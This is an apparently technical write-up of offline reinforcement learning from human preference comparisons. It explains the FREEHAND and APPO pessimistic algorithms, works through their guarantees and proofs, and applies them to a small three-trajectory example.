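With 1,000 comparisons and the bound that Zhu and colleagues use, the first weight is wrong by about 2.4. This affects only one logged pair in a thousand, so on its own it produces a root-mean-square error of only 0.07. Adding more comparisons in the same pattern improves the measured fit but leaves the policy just as bad. The printed proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, although the theorem is stated for any number above one.

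The pessimistic version keeps all weights within the distance $\omega$ of the fitted ones, as measured above, and gives each policy its lowest value in that set. Apart from the cap on the size of the weights, the minimum has a closed form:

$$\hat J(\pi)=v_\pi^{\top}\hat\theta-\omega\,C_{\mathrm{lin}}(\pi),$$

where $v_\pi$ is the average feature difference between the policy and the reference. The penalty is therefore the coverage coefficient multiplied by the statistical error. With action 3 as the reference, the penalty for action 4 shrinks like $1/\sqrt M$. Nobody has compared action 4 with anything, but it differs from action 3 exactly as action 1 differs from action 2, and the labels cover that difference well. For actions 1 and 2, the factor $\sqrt M$ in the coefficient cancels the $1/\sqrt M$ in $\omega$, so the penalty never shrinks.

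If the true weights lie in the set, actions 1 and 2 score at most $-0.9$ and $-1$, while action 3 scores 0. The pessimist therefore chooses action 3 or action 4 and loses at most 0.1, even when the one unlucky label makes the fit inaccurate.

### FREEHAND line by line

A confidence set around fitted weights is hard to extend to neural networks. When Zhu and colleagues try to extend it to nonlinear rewards, their error bound contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward model and doesn't vanish with more data. FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, instead uses likelihood to define the confidence set, which works for any class of reward models.

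Uehara and Sun (2021) applied an earlier form of this idea to ordinary offline reinforcement learning in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, treating the reward as known and the environment as uncertain. Their algorithm, CPPO, considers only models of the environment that fit the logged data, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. FREEHAND does the same with models of the reward.

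Its first line lists the inputs: the labelled pairs, a slack $\zeta\ge 0$, a reference distribution of trajectories $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the true transition probabilities, which the basic version assumes to be known. The second line fits the reward by maximum likelihood. Write $\ell(r)$ for the sum of the log-probabilities that a candidate $r$ assigns to the recorded labels. The learner computes

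$$\hat r\in\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal G_r}\ell(r).$$

The third line builds the confidence set:

$$\mathcal R=\{\,r\in\mathcal G_r:\ \ell(r)\ge \ell(\hat r)-\zeta\,\}.$$

With a slack of 2, for example, a model stays in the set if the probability it assigns to the recorded labels is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, of the best model's. A slack of 0 leaves only the best-fitting models, and the method becomes greedy.

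The fourth line chooses the policy:

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the value of $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the model in the set that is least favourable to it. The outer maximum then takes the policy whose worst case is best. The search includes policies that remember the whole episode.

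The subtracted term cancels the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Without it, the inner minimisation could lower every policy's value by the same large amount without reducing the likelihood. The minimum value would then reflect how low returns can go within the class, and could hide real differences between policies.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons of the two determine the second weight but give no information about the first. The rewards of both actions therefore have unlimited uncertainty when measured from zero, although the learner knows which action is better. Using the second action as the reference instead gives the first a coverage coefficient of at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

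### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues assumes that the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal G_r$, that all returns lie between 0 and a known maximum, and that the judges follow the assumed link function. The slack must be a suitable constant times $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any target policy $\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}$,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\;C_r(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{M}}.$$

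$C_r$ is the coverage coefficient relative to the reward class, and the theorem requires it to be finite only for the target. The factor $\kappa$ accounts for the difficulty of inferring returns from preference probabilities. The bracketing number $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class by counting the bands of width $1/M$ needed to enclose the preference probabilities of every candidate. For a finite class, it is at most the number of candidates. Only its logarithm enters the bound, so going from a thousand candidates to a million roughly doubles the number of comparisons required. For linear rewards, the logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of features.

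The error falls as $1/\sqrt M$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Zhan and colleagues don't give a value for the constant $c$, so we can use the theorem to work out how the required number of comparisons scales, but not how many a given project needs. For linear rewards, the theorem recovers the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

The proof first shows that the true reward $r^\star$ is unlikely to fall outside the set. For any fixed alternative reward $r$, the ratio of the data's probability under $r$ to its probability under $r^\star$ has mean 1 over the random labels. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The log-likelihood of $r$ therefore exceeds that of $r^\star$ by more than $\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. Making the bound hold for all $\mathcal N$ bands at once raises the margin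 to about $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$.

Every model in the set must predict the logged comparisons about as well as the true model does. Its mean squared error on return differences is at most of order $\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/M$.

The last part uses pessimism. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the value of $\pi$ relative to the reference under $r$, and $L(\pi)$ for its minimum over the set. Then

$$V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-V_{r^\star}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-L(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}).$$

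The first inequality holds because $r^\star$ is in the set, so the minimum can't exceed the true value. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest minimum of all policies. The remaining term is the amount by which the least favourable model underestimates the target's value, and $C_r$ limits how far this error can exceed the error on the logs. The bound doesn't include the error on $\hat\pi$, so the logs don't need to cover every candidate policy.

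The same argument shows that the learner does no worse than the reference, provided that some policy in the search produces the reference trajectories. Under every reward model, the reference has a value of exactly 0 relative to itself, so $L(\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=0$. The chosen policy has the highest minimum, so $L(\hat\pi)\ge 0$. Since $r^\star$ is in the set,

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=V_{r^\star}(\hat\pi)\ge L(\hat\pi)\ge 0.$$

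Neither $C_r$ nor $M$ appears in this result. The advantage of using the logs as the reference is that, with high probability, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour that produced the data. With no labels and a rich reward class, the safest choice is to copy the logs, and labels allow the policy to depart from them. If the learner has to estimate the reference value from $M$ logged trajectories, this adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/M}$.

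### The three trajectories under a slack of 2

In the example with trajectories A, B and C, judges preferred B to A in 73 of 100 comparisons and C to A in both of two. The returns $b$ and $c$ relative to A lie between $-3$ and 3. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(b,c)=73\log\sigma(b)+27\log\sigma(-b)+2\log\sigma(c).$$

At the fitted values, $b\approx0.99$ and $c=3$, the part for B is $-58.33$ and the part for C is $-0.10$. With a slack of 2, the confidence set contains every pair $(b,c)$ whose total is at least $-60.42$.

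To find the lowest compatible value of B, leave $c$ at 3 and spend all of the slack on $b$:

$$73\log\sigma(b)+27\log\sigma(-b)=-60.33\quad\Rightarrow\quad b\approx0.56.$$

This is about two standard errors below the estimate. For C, leave $b$ at its fitted value and spend the slack on $c$:

$$2\log\sigma(c)=-2.10\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma(c)\approx0.35\quad\Rightarrow\quad c\approx\log\frac{0.35}{0.65}\approx-0.62.$$

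The same slack lowers B by 0.43 and C by 3.62, because two labels constrain a return far less than a hundred do. The table also shows the scores with the logs as the reference.

| Policy | Fitted return relative to A | Lowest value relative to A | Lowest value relative to the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Always B | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Always C | 3 | −0.62 | −1.01 |
| Copy the logs | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 |

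The pessimist picks B with either reference, whereas the greedy learner picked C. Fifty rare trajectories like C would not change the pessimist's choice, because two wins out of two leave each of them at $-0.62$, too low to displace B. The greedy learner had a 98% chance of choosing one of those fifty.

The true return of C in this example is $-1$, which lies outside the confidence set. The set would need a slack of about 2.5 to include it. The theorem's premise therefore fails for this unlucky draw, but the pessimistic method still gets the right answer because C's score only has to fall below B's.

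The calculation also assumes that a policy always picks the same trajectory. FREEHAND can choose among trajectories at random, and here it would pick C about 8.5% of the time and B otherwise, so this form of pessimism doesn't always avoid rare trajectories. Mixing raises the worst-case value from 0.56 to 0.65 because both returns share one slack. A model that uses all of it to lower B's return has to leave C's at 3, so picking C occasionally hedges against that model. However, mixing also lowers the true average return from 0.99 to about 0.82.

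### When the transitions are unknown

The basic algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities are known, so it can compute the value of any policy under any reward model. Zhan and colleagues remove this assumption with a second confidence set. At each step, the learner fits the transition probabilities to the logged next states by maximum likelihood, then keeps every transition model whose log-likelihood is within a chosen slack of the best. The inner minimum is taken over both sets, so the algorithm evaluates each policy under the least favourable combination of reward and transition models.

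The error bound gains a second term:

$$H\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_P(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})^2\,\log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{M}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $C_P$ is the coverage coefficient for transitions, and $\mathcal N_P$ measures the size of the class of transition models. The proof replaces the true transitions with the candidate ones, one step at a time. Each replacement can divert some episodes to trajectories whose returns differ by up to $r_{\max}$, and there are $H$ replacements. The learner needs only models of single steps, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The term doesn't contain $\kappa$ either, because the logs show next states directly.

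But the learned policy is no longer guaranteed to perform as well as the logs. Under a wrong transition model, even the behaviour policy can appear to do worse than the logged trajectories, so its lowest score may be below zero. If the target is the behaviour policy itself, the reward term of the bound vanishes and the transition term remains, with $C_P\le1$. The learned policy may then fall short of the logs by as much as the transition term, which shrinks as the data grow.

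### What pessimism gives up

Suppose C is actually better than A by 2. It then wins both comparisons 78% of the time, in which case the learner sees the same labels as before. The pessimistic learner still picks B and loses about 1. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since its bound is loose for targets that the logs barely cover.

More comparisons between C and A would correct the mistake quickly. If C won all of them, the pessimist would switch to C after the fifth, when C's lowest compatible value reaches 0.57. At the original rate of 2 such comparisons in every 102, reaching five would take about 255 comparisons in total. If C were worse than A by 1, it would win five in a row about once in 700 attempts. An online learner would look for such comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that their error bound also suggests querying pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by the data.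 With a fixed dataset, the pessimist can keep choosing a worse option indefinitely.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often unfamiliar options turn out well. Suppose that each rare trajectory is worth either 2 or $-1$ relative to A. Two straight wins are about 11 times as likely for a trajectory worth 2 as for one worth $-1$. After seeing them, a learner that maximises its average return should choose C over B if more than about 16% of all rare trajectories are worth 2. A pessimistic learner ignores this percentage. That seems sensible in medicine, where most departures from established practice may do harm, but it could forgo a lot of return in a field where the logged behaviour is poor and most alternatives are better.

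Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism is close to the best possible approach in the worst case. Given enough comparisons, every method loses at least on the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/M}$ on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most $\Lambda$. The pessimistic learner matches this bound up to constant factors. A learner that chooses C does better if C is good and worse if it is bad, and we can't tell from the lower bound which case is more common.

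Uehara and Sun also propose a second algorithm, for users willing to specify a prior distribution over environments. It repeatedly samples a model from the posterior and improves the policy slightly within that model, with no explicit penalty for uncertainty. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior, and they acknowledge that it lacks CPPO's worst-case protection. They developed it for known rewards, so applying it to comparisons would also require a prior over rewards.

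### The nested optimisation

The fourth line of FREEHAND is hard to carry out with a neural network. Each inner minimum takes one equation when there are three trajectories, and it has the closed form given earlier when rewards are linear. With a neural network, the confidence set is an irregular region in a space of perhaps millions of weights, and finding the model in it that is least favourable to a policy is itself a difficult optimisation problem. The learner would have to solve that problem again for each policy it considers.

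An approximate solution can undermine the guarantee, because the proof requires the computed score of $\hat\pi$ to be no higher than its true value. If the inner search stops at a model that is only somewhat unfavourable, the score may be too high. The outer search will favour policies with inflated scores, so it can select the overrated policies that pessimism was meant to exclude.

Zhan and colleagues concede that the step is computationally hard in general, and propose a Lagrangian version. It replaces the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty of weight $\beta$:

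$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\ell(r)\Big).$$

The learner can then train a policy network and a reward network by alternating gradient steps. In each round, it runs the current policy to obtain one trajectory, draws another from the reference, and picks a labelled pair. The reward update lowers the return assigned to the policy's trajectory, raises the return assigned to the reference trajectory, and improves the fit to the label. The policy update makes actions more likely when they lead to high returns under the current reward network.

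The $\beta$ that corresponds to a given slack depends on the policy. In the three-trajectory example, a slack of 2 corresponds to $\beta\approx0.11$ for the policy that picks B, but to $\beta\approx0.77$ for the one that picks C. With A as the reference and a single $\beta$ for all policies, the penalised objective selects A if $\beta$ is below about 0.02, B if it is between 0.02 and 0.79, and C if it is higher. Getting the right answer therefore depends on tuning $\beta$, and an offline learner can't test its policy in the environment to find out which value works.

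The proposal also requires trajectories from the current policy in the true environment, which an offline learner can't collect. A learned transition model could supply them, but its errors would then matter too. Zhan and colleagues report no experiments with this version and don't prove that the alternating steps converge. They rely on the precedent of Rigter and colleagues, who in 2022 made CPPO practical in a similar way and obtained good results on D4RL, a standard collection of logged control tasks. The D4RL data include rewards, so those results don't show that the method works with a reward learned from comparisons.

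For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues also suggest heuristic substitutes, such as a penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. This penalty takes little compute, but it treats every departure from the logs alike, including one like action 4 in their counterexample, which the labels support even though no comparison includes it.

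## Adversarial training in place of confidence sets

FREEHAND has to search an irregular region of reward models for the one least favourable to each policy it considers. APPO, the algorithm of Kang and Oh, doesn't need this region because it trains an adversary, a second model whose loss falls when the current policy looks worse than the logged behaviour. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ raises the loss when the adversary departs from the fitted reward. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, and ordinary gradient descent can be used for both. APPO has a guarantee similar to FREEHAND's, but it depends on $\lambda$, and the logs aren't enough to determine how large $\lambda$ has to be.

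### A forerunner with recorded rewards

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed this kind of training for logs that record a reward after every action. Their algorithm, ATAC, has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a function $f(s,a)$ that estimates the action-value function. Write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. The method uses two averages over the logs:

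$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],\qquad B(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\big(f(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[f(s',\pi)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The relative score $L$ is positive if the critic rates the actor's choices above the logged actions. The Bellman error $B$ is zero if the critic satisfies the Bellman equation on the logged data. The discount factor $\gamma<1$ gives less weight to later rewards and takes the place of a fixed horizon. The actor then solves

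$$\max_\pi\ L(\pi,f^\pi)\qquad\text{where}\qquad f^\pi\in\arg\min_f\big\{L(\pi,f)+\beta\,B(\pi,f)\big\}.$$

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing how the follower will respond. Here the actor leads, and the critic responds with the value function that rates the actor lowest while staying close to the recorded rewards.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is no worse than the behaviour policy for any $\beta\ge 0$. The true value function $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, and the critic could always have chosen it, so

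$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big)=L(\pi,Q^\pi)+\beta B(\pi,Q^\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi,f^\pi)+\beta B(\pi,f^\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi,f^\pi).$$

The score therefore never overstates a policy's advantage over the logs. As in FREEHAND's comparison with the logs, the behaviour policy always scores 0, so the highest-scoring actor can't be worse than the behaviour policy. This holds even at $\beta=0$, where the critic ignores the rewards and the actor imitates the logs. With a finite number $N$ of logged transitions, the result holds up to an error that vanishes as $N$ grows, provided $\beta$ grows more slowly than $N$.

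The proof assumes that the actor can represent the behaviour policy. On one D4RL dataset from a simulated hopping robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for every tested $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while a version that scored policies by their absolute value did so only for a narrow range of $\beta$. But on eight datasets based on human demonstrations of hand movements, Cheng and colleagues found no $\beta$ that improved on the behaviour policy. They suspect their policy networks could not represent it.

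Cheng and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each dataset by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a strictly offline learner can't do. They argue that a practitioner with limited access to the environment could start at $\beta=0$ and raise it gradually, since no setting should perform worse than existing practice. Their analysis sets $\beta$ in proportion to $N^{2/3}$ to compete with the best policy that the logs cover, and the error then shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$. A hard constraint on the Bellman error would improve the rate to $N^{-1/2}$, but they consider it impractical to implement.

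### The game between policy and reward

Preference data contain no rewards, so the learner can't compute a Bellman error against them. Kang and Oh use the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$ as the anchor instead. The policy leads and a reward model follows:

$$\max_\pi\ \big[J(\pi;r^\pi)-J(\mu;r^\pi)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad r^\pi\in\arg\min_r\big\{J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r)\big\}.$$

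As in FREEHAND with the logs as the reference, the policy's score is its advantage over the logs under an unfavourable reward. The penalty is

$$\mathcal E(r)=\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big]\Big|.$$

The learner estimates it by drawing pairs of logged trajectories, computing the difference in return within each pair under $r$ and under $\hat r$, and averaging the absolute gap between the two differences. This requires no labels, so the pairs can come from the unlabelled trajectories.

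A more obvious penalty is the likelihood gap, the amount by which $r$ fits the labels worse than $\hat r$ does. Kang and Oh reject it because a penalty can replace a hard limit on the likelihood only with the right Lagrange multiplier, which their game doesn't include. In the three-trajectory example, the multiplier that matched a slack of 2 was about seven times as large for C as for B.

The difficulty arises because the likelihood is flat near its maximum. A small departure $x$ from the fit gives the adversary a penalty of roughly $x^2$ but lowers the policy's score in proportion to $x$, so the adversary always gains from some departure. More labels don't make that departure smaller, because the loss is an average over labels. With a weight of 5, the adversary would lower B's return in the example from 0.99 to about $-0.1$ even if the learner had unlimited labels.

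An absolute difference instead has a sharp corner at zero. Once $\lambda$ is large enough, even a tiny departure from zero increases the penalty by more than the adversary gains, so the adversary leaves B at 0.99. A constant $\lambda$ can therefore work at any sample size. ATAC squares its Bellman error, which makes the penalty flat at zero, so its $\beta$ has to grow with the data.

### Scoring a policy without running it

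The adversary needs $J(\pi;r)$, the return the current policy would earn under a candidate reward. Kang and Oh first describe a version called APPO-rollout, which runs the policy in the environment every round and averages over the new episodes. An offline learner can't do this, so for the main algorithm they rewrite the problem in terms of logged data.

The rewriting starts from the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning. Take one logged episode, and let $V_h^\pi$ be the value function of $\pi$ under the candidate reward $r$. Then

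$$V_1^\pi(s_1)-\sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,a_h)=\sum_{h=1}^H\Big[V_h^\pi(s_h)-r_h(s_h,a_h)-V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})\Big],$$

because every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and $V_{H+1}^\pi=0$. Now average over logged episodes. The left-hand side becomes $J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)$. On the right, the Bellman equation says that $r_h(s_h,a_h)+V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})$ has average $Q_h^\pi(s_h,a_h)$, so

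$$J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu_h}\big[Q_h^\pi(s,\pi)-Q_h^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

All the states on the right-hand side come from the logs, so the learner only has to compute which actions $\pi$ would choose in them. It can do this without acting in the environment.

It still needs $Q^\pi$, which differs for every candidate reward. Working it out for each candidate would mean solving a separate evaluation problem every time. Kang and Oh reverse the order: the adversary chooses a value function $f$, and the reward follows from it. The Bellman equation gives the implied reward

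$$r_h^{f,\pi}(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big],\qquad f_{H+1}=0.$$

If $f$ assigns a value of 5 to an action, and the states that follow are worth 3 on average under $\pi$, the action's implied reward must be 2. By construction, $f$ is the exact action-value function of $\pi$ under this reward, so it can replace $Q^\pi$ in the lemma. The adversary's problem becomes

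$$\min_f\ \sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu_h}\big[f_h(s,\pi)-f_h(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal E\big(r^{f,\pi}\big).$$

This is a single unconstrained minimisation. The environment's transitions appear only in the implied reward, where the learner can replace them with a model fitted to the logs.

### APPO step by step

1. Fit the reward $\hat r$ to the labels and the transition probabilities $\hat P$ to the unlabelled trajectories, both by maximum likelihood. Start with a policy $\pi^1$ that chooses every action with equal probability.
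2. In round $t$, find the value function $f^t$ that minimises the adversary's objective for the current policy $\pi^t$, using the logged data and $\hat P$.
3. Update the policy in every state with $\pi_h^{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_h^t(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta f_h^t(s,a)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. After $T$ rounds, return the mixture of $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^T$. At the start of each episode, the mixture picks one of these policies at random and follows it to the end.

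The update multiplies the odds between two actions by $e^{\eta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their values. In the theory, $\eta=\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal A|/(R^2T)}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R$ is the largest possible return and $T$ is the number of rounds. With three actions, $R=3$ and 1,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.016. Even when two actions differ in value by the full 3, the odds of the better one rise by only 5% per round.

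These small steps are necessary because the adversary updates $f^t$ whenever the policy changes. A policy that jumped to the best action under the latest $f^t$ could oscillate indefinitely. The same update also follows from trust region policy optimisation, a standard deep reinforcement learning method that limits how far a policy can move in one step, so existing software can run this part of the algorithm.

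### The guarantee

Theorem 4.1 of Kang and Oh assumes that the true reward and the true transitions belong to the classes $\mathcal R$ and $\mathcal P$ that the learner searches. The value class $\mathcal F$ must contain the action-value function of every policy under every candidate reward. The trajectory concentrability $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ of the optimal policy must be finite, and $\lambda$ must exceed it, though only by a constant factor. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$ is at most of the order

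$$\kappa\,C_{\mathrm{tr}}\sqrt{\frac{H\,S_{\mathcal R}}{M}}\;+\;RH\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\,S_{\mathcal F},\ S_{\mathcal P}\}}{N}}\;+\;RH\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}},$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs and $N$ the number of unlabelled pairs. The sizes of the three classes enter only through the logarithms $S_{\mathcal R}=\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$, $S_{\mathcal F}=\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ and $S_{\mathcal P}=\log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. The labels, the unlabelled data and the rounds of training each contribute one term.

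To halve the error, the learner needs four times as many labels and rounds, but sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories. The policy after $T$ rounds depends on all the value functions chosen so far, so the set of possible policies grows with every round. The unlabelled data have to give accurate averages for all of them, which puts $T$ inside the middle term. Since $T$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, $N$ has to grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$. For an episode of ten steps with two actions and a target error of $R/10$, the formula gives about 700 million pairs, before the unstated constant and the logarithm of the size of $\mathcal F$. FREEHAND needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and Kang and Oh present the difference as a trade-off for a method that a computer can actually run.

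The sufficient number of unlabelled trajectories is probably higher than stated. The adversary's objective multiplies the penalty, including any sampling error in it, by $\lambda$, but the printed proof omits this factor from the error. Restoring it increases the middle term by a factor of about $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and the sufficient number of unlabelled trajectories by a factor of $C_{\mathrm{tr}}^2$. The rate in $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

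Kang and Oh also say that APPO's label requirement matches FREEHAND's. The two requirements depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ in the same way, but they differ in how they depend on coverage. FREEHAND's grows with $C_r^2$, which is at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, while APPO's grows with $C_{\mathrm{tr}}^2$. For a target with a trajectory ratio of 100, APPO's guarantee can therefore require 100 times as many labels.

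### Where the error comes from

The proof divides the loss of each round's policy into a label error, an adversary error and a regret. Write $V_r(\pi)=J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)$ for a policy's advantage over the logs under $r$, and $r^t$ for the reward implied by $f^t$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi^t)=\;&\underbrace{V_{r^\star}(\pi^\star)-V_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{label error}}\\&+\underbrace{\big[V_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)-V_{r^t}(\pi^\star)\big]-\big[V_{r^\star}(\pi^t)-V_{r^t}(\pi^t)\big]}_{\text{adversary error}}\\&+\underbrace{V_{r^t}(\pi^\star)-V_{r^t}(\pi^t)}_{\text{regret}}.\end{aligned}$$

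The label error is the error from using the fitted reward $\hat r$ to evaluate the optimal policy. Let $\epsilon_r$ be the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ on differences between logged returns. This error shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$. Reweighting from the logs to the optimal policy multiplies the mean squared error by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, so the label error is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}\,\epsilon_r$.

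The adversary error is where pessimism enters. The adversary may have chosen a reward that badly underrates the optimal policy, but any such distortion also shows up in the penalty:

$$V_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)-V_{r^t}(\pi^\star)\;\le\;C_{\mathrm{tr}}\,\mathcal E(r^t)\;\le\;\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^t).$$

This is the step that requires $\lambda>C_{\mathrm{tr}}$. The adversary could also have chosen the true reward, since $\mathcal F$ contains the corresponding value function. It preferred $r^t$, so

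$$V_{r^t}(\pi^t)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^t)\;\le\;V_{r^\star}(\pi^t)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^\star).$$

Adding the two inequalities bounds the adversary error by $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^\star)\le\lambda\,\epsilon_r$, apart from errors due to finite unlabelled data. The current policy's coverage drops out, leaving only the optimal policy's. The factor $\lambda$ in front of $\epsilon_r$ is why the theorem has $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, whereas the label error alone would give $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$.

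The regret measures how much better the optimal policy would have done against the sequence of adversaries. It can be large in a single round, but the exponential update keeps its average over $T$ rounds below $RH\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/(2T)}$, whatever value functions the adversary chooses.

APPO also inherits part of ATAC's safety relative to the logs. The policy $\hat\pi$ that solves the game again scores at least 0. The inequality that bounded the adversary's choice then gives

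$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;-\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^\star).$$

The corresponding shortfall is zero in ATAC because the logs contain the true rewards. APPO's anchor can be wrong, and a larger $\lambda$ allows the learned policy to perform further below the behaviour in the logs.

### The three trajectories under three penalties

In the running example, A, B and C make up 59%, 40% and 1% of the logs. The fitted returns relative to A are 0.995 for B and 3 for C, and both returns must lie between $-3$ and 3. A's return can stay at 0, since only differences between returns matter here too.

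Consider a policy that always picks a trajectory with log share $p$. If the adversary lowers the return of that trajectory by $x$, the policy's value falls by $x$ and the logs' average falls by $px$, so the score changes by $-(1-p)x$. Two random logged trajectories include exactly one copy of it with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the adversary's reward is off by $x$ on each such pair. The penalty therefore rises by $2p(1-p)x$, and the adversary's whole objective changes by

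$$-(1-p)x+2\lambda p(1-p)x=(1-p)\,x\,(2\lambda p-1).$$

If $\lambda<1/(2p)$, this is negative for every $x$, and the adversary lowers the return to the floor. Above that threshold, the adversary leaves the return at the fitted value. The threshold is below 1 for A, 1.25 for B and 50 for C.

At $\lambda=5$, the adversary leaves A and B alone and pushes C down to $-3$. The scores are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{A:}\quad&0-(0.40\times0.995+0.01\times3)\approx-0.43,\\ \text{B:}\quad&0.995-(0.40\times0.995+0.01\times3)\approx0.57,\\ \text{C:}\quad&-3-(0.40\times0.995-0.01\times3)\approx-3.37,\end{aligned}$$

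and the learner picks B. At $\lambda=1$, the adversary also pushes B to the floor, where its score is $-3-(-0.40\times3+0.01\times3)=-1.83$. At $\lambda=60$, C keeps its fitted return of 3 and scores $3-0.43=2.57$.

| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | −1.83 | −3.37 | A |
| 5 | −0.43 | 0.57 | −3.37 | B |
| 60 | −0.43 | 0.57 | 2.57 | C |

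Any $\lambda$ between 1.25 and 50 gives the right answer, and the theorem requires $\lambda$ above 2.5, the trajectory ratio of B. If C is worse than A by 1, the fit is wrong by 4 on about 2% of logged pairs, so $\mathcal E(r^\star)\approx0.08$. The bound then allows the learner to fall at most 0.4 below the logs at $\lambda=5$ and at most 4.8 below them at $\lambda=60$. At $\lambda=60$ the learner picks C and falls 1.39 below the logs, which is within the bound.

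The fallback on A at $\lambda=1$ happens only if each policy must always pick the same trajectory. APPO's policies can randomise, and one that copies the logs scores 0, which is higher than A's score. The adversary does not change a trajectory's reward as long as the policy's probability $q$ of picking it satisfies $q-p\le2\lambda p(1-p)$, with a similar condition for groups of trajectories. The best mixture at $\lambda=1$ picks B about 86% of the time, A 11% and C 3%. At $\lambda=5$ it picks B 89% of the time and C 11%. The true average returns of these two mixtures are about 0.83 and 0.78, compared with 0.99 from always picking B.

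The threshold $1/(2p)$ depends on how often a trajectory appears in the logs, not on how many labels support its fitted return. In the confidence-set calculation, five straight wins for C were enough to change the choice. With $\lambda=5$, APPO would still push C to the floor after thousands of wins if C still made up only 1% of the logs. More labels make the fitted reward more accurate, but a learner with a fixed $\lambda$ can't benefit from that accuracy on trajectories whose threshold exceeds $\lambda$.

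### Choosing λ

The learner can't calculate the lower limit on $\lambda$, because $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ compares the logged data with an optimal policy, which is unknown. If $\lambda$ is too small, the adversary can make good policies look bad, and if it is too large, the method becomes the greedy learner. No check on the logged data can distinguish these cases with certainty, because the data don't determine the true return of a rare trajectory.

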